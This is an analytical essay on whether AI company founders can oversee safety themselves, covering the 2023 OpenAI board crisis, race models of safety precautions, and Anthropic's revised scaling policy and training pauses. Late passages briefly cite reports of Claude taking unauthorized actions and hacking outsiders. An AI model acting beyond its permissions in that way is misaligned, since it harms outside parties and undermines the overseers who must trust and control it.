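The directors complained mostly about what Altman told them or didn't tell them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner found out because an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Shivon Zilis, a board member at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis has close ties to Musk, but her account is consistent with Toner's.

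Two complaints concerned safety reviews. A joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed new models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

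The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

In October 2023 Altman tried to have Toner removed from the board. She had co-written a research paper that criticised some of OpenAI's safety practices, and he worried about how it would look to regulators who were already investigating the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) cites several people who said that Altman had misrepresented directors' views to other directors. He allegedly told some of them that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", which McCauley disputed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman remembered the conversations very differently. But during the later negotiations he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views.

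Altman did have a case against Toner. Sutskever remembered her paper as praising Anthropic and thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish, and at one point he supported her removal. But directors' seats are not secure if the CEO can push them out for criticising the company's safety practices.

The independent directors then asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo, at the start of which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of weakening his executives and turning them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors, because he believed that if Altman heard about the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". He used a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. Bloomberg reported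 that other employees who approached the board also feared what would happen if Altman found out.

### Four days in November

The directors dismissed Altman in a video meeting on a Friday, without warning investors or staff. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job. They made Murati interim CEO. Brockman was to stay on as president, but resigned in protest the same day.

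At a meeting that weekend, Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the whole executive team would quit otherwise. When the executives argued that OpenAI's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied, in Sutskever's recollection, that it would be consistent. Her reply is defensible as a statement of a non-profit director's duty, because directors may have to let a company fail if it becomes a danger to the people it is meant to benefit. But it was very unlikely to win over people who had spent years building the company, and Sutskever himself thought it was wrong in the circumstances.

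That weekend, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei joining a call about it. He was very unhappy with the idea. The other directors were more open to it, but practical obstacles ended the talks almost at once. The directors also replaced Murati, who was now pressing for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. The directors' search for new leaders after the firing suggests they had planned very little beyond the vote.

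By Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board brought Altman back. Published counts of the signatures range from 738 to more than 750, or at least 95% of the staff.

Microsoft had made the threat believable. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied much of its computing power, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them into a new subsidiary. It had this influence without a vote on OpenAI's board.

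Employees also had money at stake. Before the firing, OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The firing put that sale in doubt, and few buyers would pay that price for a company whose staff were leaving.

On November 21 the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, but they refused to sign a statement clearing him of wrongdoing. They also insisted that D'Angelo stay on the board, partly so that someone there would remember what had happened. Altman did not get his board seat back until a law firm had investigated the affair.

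### Why so many people signed

Employees could have signed the letter whatever they thought of Altman's honesty. Suppose an employee's job and shares are worth 100 to them if OpenAI survives and nothing if it collapses, and a job at Microsoft is worth 60. If *q* is the probability that OpenAI collapses without Altman, staying is worth 100 × (1 − *q*), so the employee does better by leaving when *q* is above 40%.

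If only a few colleagues plan to leave, *q* might be 10%. Staying is then worth 90, so the employee would not carry out a threat to quit. If almost everyone has signed, *q* might be 90%, which makes staying worth only 10, and the employee would leave. Each signature therefore makes the next one more likely, and the company can go from having few employees willing to leave to having almost all of them willing over a weekend. Without Microsoft's offer, the next best job might have been worth only 30, and the employee would have left only if *q* exceeded 70%.

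This calculation is the same whether or not Altman misled the board. Some of the staff who signed the letter may have been bluffing, since signing is much easier than resigning, but the directors had no safe way to find out.

Some employees also had reasons besides money to want Altman as CEO. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she had wanted him back because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She still wanted him to remain CEO because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

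### Conflicting explanations

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report.

According to the summary, the old board's public statement had given its reasons accurately, and a breakdown of trust had led to the firing, not worry about the safety of OpenAI's products, the speed of their development, or the company's finances. The directors had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted in a hurry, without holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had the right to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

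WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal does not show that the board was wrong to remove him, because a board may have good reason to dismiss a CEO even when it is not obliged to. Nor did WilmerHale find that the directors were wrong to distrust him. Gerut pointed out that the summary never explained what caused the loss of trust. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the investigation. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but they had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should have been removed would have reopened the crisis.

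Toner gave a fuller account in a 2024 podcast, saying that executives had shown the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations". In video testimony for the 2026 trial, she described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said there was no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley gave similar evidence: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

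The directors' account is consistent with WilmerHale's finding about product safety. They claimed that they could not rely on Altman to tell them if he was about to release a dangerous model, not that he was about to release one. Saying that the firing "was not about safety" could mislead, because two of the complaints were about whether models had passed a safety review.

Schizer drew the same distinction in court. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming the allegation was true, and Sutskever's evidence shows how little the directors knew about it.

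Sutskever's memo had accused Altman of misleading Murati about a colleague's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed Deployment Safety Board review. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. He had relied on Murati. He had not spoken to the colleague, or to several other people the memo named as witnesses, because "it didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

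This damages the memo but not the whole case against Altman. Some of the directors' complaints, such as the surprise over ChatGPT, came from their own experience. Sutskever's testimony against Altman also deserves more belief than usual because it went against his own financial interests. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He still confirmed in court that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI.

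Altman denied the accusation. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

The trial did not settle whether the 2023 board was justified. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that on May 18, 2026, the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had filed them too late, without ruling on their merits. A ruling on the merits would not have required the jury to judge the board's decision either, because the case was about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business.

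### Co-founders on both sides

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had all helped to start OpenAI for the same stated purpose, so the conflict was not between committed safety advocates on the board and a commercial founder. Sutskever had shown his commitment by turning down a $6 million salary at Google to join, and in July 2023 he had formed a team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. His disagreements with Altman suggest that founder commitment is not a reliable guide to what a company should do.

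Sutskever changed sides within days. He testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He still believed what he had written in the memo. Both times he could say that he was protecting the mission, first from Altman and then from the consequences of removing him. His motives may have been mixed, since Altman had reduced his responsibilities in October and he owned a large stake in the company. He denied worrying about his shares that weekend. An outsider who knew only that he was deeply committed to safety could not have predicted his vote on Friday or his reversal on Monday.

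Other founders also thought they should be in charge. Anthropic's leaders were ready to discuss running OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk, who left the board in 2018, later cast himself in court as the defender of the company's original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control for himself and had suggested it might pass to his children.

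In the same testimony, Altman gave one of the better arguments against the claim that a founder's commitment to safety can replace independent oversight. He said that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control artificial general intelligence, "no matter how good their intents are".

### The argument for deferring to the founder

Defenders of founder control can cite this board as evidence for their view. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". He had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley that year, and they did not attend every meeting in person. The board took the word of two executives, both of whom were calling for Altman's return within days. It misjudged nearly everyone's reaction and came close to destroying the company. Hundreds of people who worked with Altman, including the entire senior leadership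 team, asked for his return. On this view, part-time outsiders should leave a founder alone unless he has plainly broken the law.

The criticism of the directors' methods is fair. Even a two-week inquiry could have established whether GPT-4 Turbo had passed its review, and WilmerHale later showed that lawyers could get access to the documents and witnesses.

But the company's chief scientist and chief technology officer had brought the directors evidence for their doubts. Both executives understood the technology and worked with Altman constantly, so they were the kind of well-informed insiders on whom the case for founder oversight depends. A board that deferred to the founder would have had to ignore their evidence.

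The staff letter is also poor evidence that the board had misjudged Altman's honesty. Most of the people who signed it had not seen the memo, and Murati, who had supplied much of the memo's evidence, signed anyway. The letter shows that employees thought OpenAI needed Altman, and they may well have been right. A founder can be dishonest with the board and still be very hard to replace, and a company in that position needs, if anything, more oversight.

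### The problem of checking what a CEO reports

A second reading starts from the directors' statement that Altman's lack of candour had hindered their work. They were supposed to judge whether he was putting the mission first, and they depended on him for much of what they knew. When McCauley joined the board, she believed OpenAI's structure could resist investor pressure, but it could do so only if the leadership kept the board informed.

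This loss of trust explains the firing better than anything else does. It shows why a series of fairly small episodes led to such a drastic step. Directors can correct a CEO's mistake about one safety approval, but if they come to think that he tells them whatever suits him, they have to discount everything he reports, including what he says about the next and more dangerous model. The loss of trust also explains why the directors could not point to a single terrible act when the executives asked for one.

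The crisis doesn't show that Altman's commitment to safety was false. He might have cared a great deal about safety and seen the board as a nuisance, or he might have been careless about what he told different people. The directors could not tell which, and the difference mattered little for oversight.

The directors did have ways to check on safety, however. Since Toner was able to find out that the committee had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements, the board could have arranged to receive the committee's decisions directly, and to hear from the head of safety without Altman present. An internal auditor who reported to the board could also have checked which enhancements the committee had approved. In March 2024 the new board created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which, had it existed earlier, might have brought employees' complaints to the directors sooner. But Campbell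 worried that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced.

Better information would have helped the board to decide whether to fire Altman. It would not necessarily have helped it to survive the weekend.

### Legal power and the threat to leave

The directors kept the full legal right to run OpenAI without Altman until they chose to give it up. Nobody outvoted them or took them to court. But using that right no longer had any prospect of serving the mission. If they had held out, most of the staff could have moved to Microsoft and continued much the same research under a company with no duty to put humanity first, leaving the non-profit in control of an organization with almost no employees.

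A board has legal power over a company's assets, but an AI company's most important asset is a group of researchers who can leave. Anyone the researchers will follow therefore has a kind of veto over the board, as does any investor rich enough to hire them all. Defenders of founder oversight count a founder's standing with staff as an advantage because it helps the founder enforce a refusal, but at OpenAI that standing made the board's attempt to remove the founder fail.

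The directors made their position much worse by refusing to explain their decision. The executives had told them to explain or resign, which suggests that a convincing explanation might have kept some of them on the board's side. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", so the board had prepared nothing to tell them. Even weeks later, the board declined to elaborate in public, citing the investigation.

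The directors may have had a good reason for their silence. Much of their evidence came from Murati and from people who feared retaliation, so a full explanation could have exposed these sources. Murati was also one of the executives demanding reasons, and the directors could not easily cite her screenshots in front of her colleagues. They also worried that if Altman apologised for one incident, everyone would assume it was the only one.

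With better preparation, the board could have finished an inquiry before the vote, written an explanation that protected its sources, and found a successor who wanted the job and would defend the decision. If the buyers agreed, it could have promised staff that the share sale would go ahead. It could also have spoken to Microsoft, whose offer did more than anything else to make mass resignation a realistic threat.

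All of this takes time and involves more people, any of whom might have told Altman. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to stop the discussions if he learned of them. If he was right, the board had to choose between losing the vote by preparing openly and losing the staff by acting in secret. To avoid this choice, a board has to prepare before it has any particular complaint, for instance by agreeing with the founder on how an inquiry would work and who would run the company during it. A founder who sincerely accepts oversight has little reason to object to that, at least while relations are good.

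Preparation might still not have been enough, because staff who believed the whole memo could have decided, as Murati did, that OpenAI was better off with Altman. According to ABC7 News, Sutskever explained that "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." Many employees probably agreed, and a board whose authority comes entirely from the structure has no good argument against that view.

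Dismissal is also the most extreme action a board can take against a founder, and the hardest for everyone else to accept. Since the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's safety committee has had the explicit power to hold back a single model, which would only require staff to wait. Employees who would resign over losing Altman might well accept a two-month delay, unless he opposed it strongly enough to threaten to leave and take them with him.

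## Whether commitment holds under fundraising and competition

Microsoft could help undo the OpenAI board's decision because it had money and computing power and was willing to hire OpenAI's staff. Founders face the same forces, since they need tens of billions of dollars from investors and suppliers and expect a competitor to release a powerful model if they hold theirs back. That expectation creates race pressure, the incentive to cut precautions so that a competitor doesn't get ahead. Race pressure can change a founder's decision even when the founder wants safety as much as before.

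### How a race erodes precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

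Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. *e*, which the researchers call enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and on those occasions it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

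*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With *μ* = 1 and two teams at maximum enmity, *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, but more teams and more enmity clearly lead to fewer precautions in this model.

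The risk in this result comes from enmity, meaning how much each team minds a rival's success. It doesn't come from greed, because every team already counts the full harm of a disaster. Founders who didn't care who built powerful AI would take every precaution, but commitment to a good outcome would produce high enmity in founders who started a company because they distrusted everyone else in the field.

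When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team's safety level rises with its lead. It equals the lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2. Knowing one another's capabilities also makes the race more dangerous overall. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, it raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. AI companies know roughly how their capabilities compare, since public benchmarks rank their models within days of release.

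*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players deploy as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. One possible reason is that a shared disaster hurts a company whether or not it deployed. If a founder is sure that a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system next month, waiting gives up the prize and avoids none of the danger.

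Neither model includes regulators, or customers who would pay more for a safer product. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, precautions always slow a team down.

### The release example with a value on staying ahead

In the release example, a model is worth 100 to the company and has an expected harm of 300. A founder who knows the true risk and counts the harm in full refuses to release it. Suppose the same founder also believes that staying ahead of careless rivals is worth 250 to the world's safety. The founder now values the release at 100 + 250 = 350, which exceeds the harm of 300, and goes ahead. The founder does this despite estimating the probability of harm correctly and seeking no personal gain.

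The founder might arrive at the 250 by estimating that a catastrophe caused by a careless rival in the lead would do a harm of 100,000, and that falling behind would make this more likely by 0.25 percentage points (0.0025 × 100,000 = 250). If the true figure were 0.1 percentage points, staying ahead would be worth only 100, and the founder should refuse. The decision therefore depends on a difference of 0.15 percentage points in how much one company's position affects the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so a founder who wants to release the model can easily fall into motivated reasoning.

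Now suppose two such founders run rival companies, and each has the same kind of model ready. Releasing it causes a net loss of 200, but it also either gains a lead worth 250 or keeps the rival from gaining one. Releasing therefore looks better by 50 to each founder, whatever the other does. Both release, neither gets ahead, and the world is 400 worse off than if both had refused.

These founders already give strangers full weight, so more commitment would not help. It could even make things worse, if caring more about the outcome led them to worry more about who was in front. An agreement that bound both companies would solve the problem. Failing that, someone other than the founder could judge what staying ahead is worth. That person should still consider the argument, because if the figure of 250 is right, refusing to release does more harm than releasing. But the founder has the largest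 interest in a high figure and is the worst-placed person to have the final say on it. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this, since it requires the board and the trust to consent when a decision rests largely on the related argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

Dario Amodei agrees that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he thinks a careful company can counteract it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) starts from the claim that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Since a sizable number of organisations can build powerful AI, a careful company reduces the total risk if it also changes how the others behave.

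Amodei expects a careful company to influence the rest of the industry in several ways. It can publish safety methods that other companies then adopt. Its responsible practices attract the best researchers, so competitors have to match those practices or lose staff. And when it publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public can oversee the industry better. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

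A safety practice can improve a company's competitive position if it attracts better researchers, so precautions may do more than slow a team down.

Some evidence supports Amodei's view. Within a few months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, according to Anthropic, and some companies later built comparable filters against requests for help with biological weapons. GovAI counts 11 other companies with such frameworks and says the frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Stelling and colleagues gave those frameworks low scores, which suggests that competitors copied the idea of a safety policy more readily than its substance.

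Amodei also admits to "a real tension". A company has more influence on its competitors when it leads them, but leading also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works to some extent when the company is behind.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic draws other companies into that race as well as into the race to be responsible. This is a bad tradeoff if even the most responsible company is far from safe, as he believes, especially since Anthropic could have some of the same influence from second place. He also has a small doubt about the hiring example, because candidates who want to seem like a good fit for Anthropic may exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them.

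The footnote matters for the question of oversight. The value of staying ahead is the difference between what Anthropic can achieve from first place and what it could achieve from second. If second place is nearly as good, the 250 in the example falls towards zero. Amodei told the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in October that the strategy is "hugely more effective" at the frontier. He may be right, but as chief executive of the company that would have to give up first place, he has a stake in that estimate.

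### The promise to pause and its replacement

Founders under competitive pressure can also change their promises. This need not be a bad sign, since AI has changed a great deal since 2023 and a founder who never revised anything would be a poor overseer. But a founder can give a plausible explanation for a change whether they have learned something or are rationalising. The change is more likely to reflect learning if the founder said beforehand what would change their mind, if it puts them at some disadvantage, and if they publish the arguments of colleagues who disagreed.

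Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The policy specified the safeguards required at each level of capability. If a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

The promise always had an exception, which GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

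Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause. In its place, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
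| Every competitor at this level has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is in a close race and one of its competitors is careless. Race pressure is strongest in that situation, so a promise would matter most there. The policy adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to the company's leaders. Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do.

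Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had also found its thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but such ambiguous evidence persuaded nobody. Its last reason was that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND has said that nobody can currently protect a model from theft by the most capable state attackers.

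GovAI's post mentions another reason, which bears directly on whether founders can act as overseers. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have brought enormous burdens or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The company was in effect conceding that a burdensome promise can distort the risk assessments of the people who made it. Anthropic removed the promise, but it could instead have kept it and let someone outside the company decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

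Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies, the reverse of a race to the top. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an honest policy to one with an exception that Anthropic would eventually use, and they value the new public risk reports. They also suggest promises Anthropic could have made regardless of its competitors, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability level. This would have cost little money but reduced management's control.

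Anthropic partly passes the first test of learning. The exception for careless competitors had been in the policy since 2024, so outsiders could have known that the promise was conditional, though GovAI says many people thought it binding and Anthropic did not correct them. Anthropic also changed the policy before it had to, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". That is more honest than waiting for an expensive pause and then cancelling it, but the company gave up the promise without testing it. The change relieved Anthropic of a large potential cost and added smaller costs, mainly for reporting. Neither the announcement nor the policy describes any disagreement among directors, trustees or staff. On these facts, the change looks like a mixture of learning and convenience, and I doubt even the people who made it could separate the two.

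### What Anthropic has given up

In the same week that it dropped the pledge to pause, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors. Many consumers admired the refusal and downloaded Claude, but Anthropic could not have counted on that when it refused. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a loss on principle. It is weaker evidence about release decisions, because the dispute was over how a customer could use a model, and refusing did not risk letting a competitor overtake Anthropic in research.

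The restricted release of Mythos Preview in April is more relevant. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software, and did not offer a model of the same class for general use until June 9. It gave up about two months of wider sales of its best product. But it was also well ahead in hacking ability at the time, and a company with a lead can be more cautious, as the race model predicts. The restriction therefore shows only how the founders act when their company is ahead.

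In September, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported a further pause, although the company had earlier said it wouldn't need one if its safeguards were followed. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

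At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

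Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because research continues while the training run waits. The 14-day wait would do more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress the group expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

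Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose roughly six weeks against its competitors, while the world gains two to three days to prepare. The loss is better evidence of commitment, but the gain is the better measure of safety, because a founder can make a real sacrifice that does little to protect people.

The six-week pause may also be a smaller sacrifice than it appears. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post of the announcement, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be reckless because an employee could expose it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the founders did not have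 to choose between safety and the share price.

The delay does fairly well on the tests for learning. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, before acting on it, and Anthropic gave up at least something by delaying. But the decision to resume depends on whether the company is satisfied with its own progress, and its leaders will judge that while their competitors keep training.

Lifland thinks Anthropic should go much further. He argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China,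 while Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. A founder who shared Lifland's view would value a slight lead much less.

### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply

A month before the delay, Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Mowshowitz lists Calvin's nine complaints. Four concern speed: Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Calvin also cited the abandoned pledge to pause and quoted Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". He objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim the company later retreated from.

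Amodei replied that the four complaints about speed concerned ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the remark better, but defended the new RSP as necessary for flexibility. He also listed costly choices from the past year that he thought far outweighed Calvin's list. They included Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon, strict biological safeguards, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

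Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of these choices. Limits on sales to China, for example, also hold back Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of the choices were schemes, but he believes other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

The two lists are mostly about different things, so comparing their lengths settles very little. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic will give up money, while Calvin's show that it has kept moving as fast as it can, and speed is what a founder in a race finds hardest to give up. The November delay was the first item that would both belong on Amodei's list and answer Calvin's main complaint. Calvin and other critics may have helped bring it about, which would support the case for outside scrutiny.

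Amodei also deserves credit for answering in public and admitting mistakes. He wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. In its policy, Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, which makes it easier for dissent to reach the public. Calvin, however, does not work for Anthropic and has no power over what it does.

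### The money raised in November

Anthropic's share sale was the largest on record, initially raising $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the public offering had reached $93.5 billion, including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares, bringing the total to $119.5 billion.

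Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale after fees and payments to shareholders who sold, but its founders still face financial pressure. Zinner reports that the company had contracts to spend $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, and roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. The sale covers the first year, but the company needs about $783 billion from other sources, equal to 24 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026.

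Anthropic's revenue is growing very fast, so it may be able to afford its financial commitments. But they still require the company to keep growing, and the surest way to do that is to keep releasing better models. The founders' extra votes protect them from shareholders who want more profit, but don't free the company from paying its bills. Several suppliers are also shareholders, and their contracts set conditions on Anthropic's financing and specify what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that there is no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to pressure the company. Even so, a founder deciding whether to hold back a model for six months would feel pressure from knowing what the company owes.

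### OpenAI's promises and pauses

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI made the boldest promise about racing. It worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence could become a race without time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to succeeding first. OpenAI suggested that this might apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

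In the race model's terms, OpenAI promised almost no enmity towards a careful competitor. Keeping that promise would remove the race pressure between the two, whereas most other promises are only commitments to resist it. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a competitor was careful enough and close enough, and it has never announced that one was. It probably came nearest to doing so over a weekend in November 2023, when its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. They had already dismissed the founder whose agreement they would otherwise have needed.

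OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI far more capable than people, over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team responsible for this work. The promise was smaller than it sounded because the amount was fixed while the company was growing. If OpenAI's computing power later increased tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

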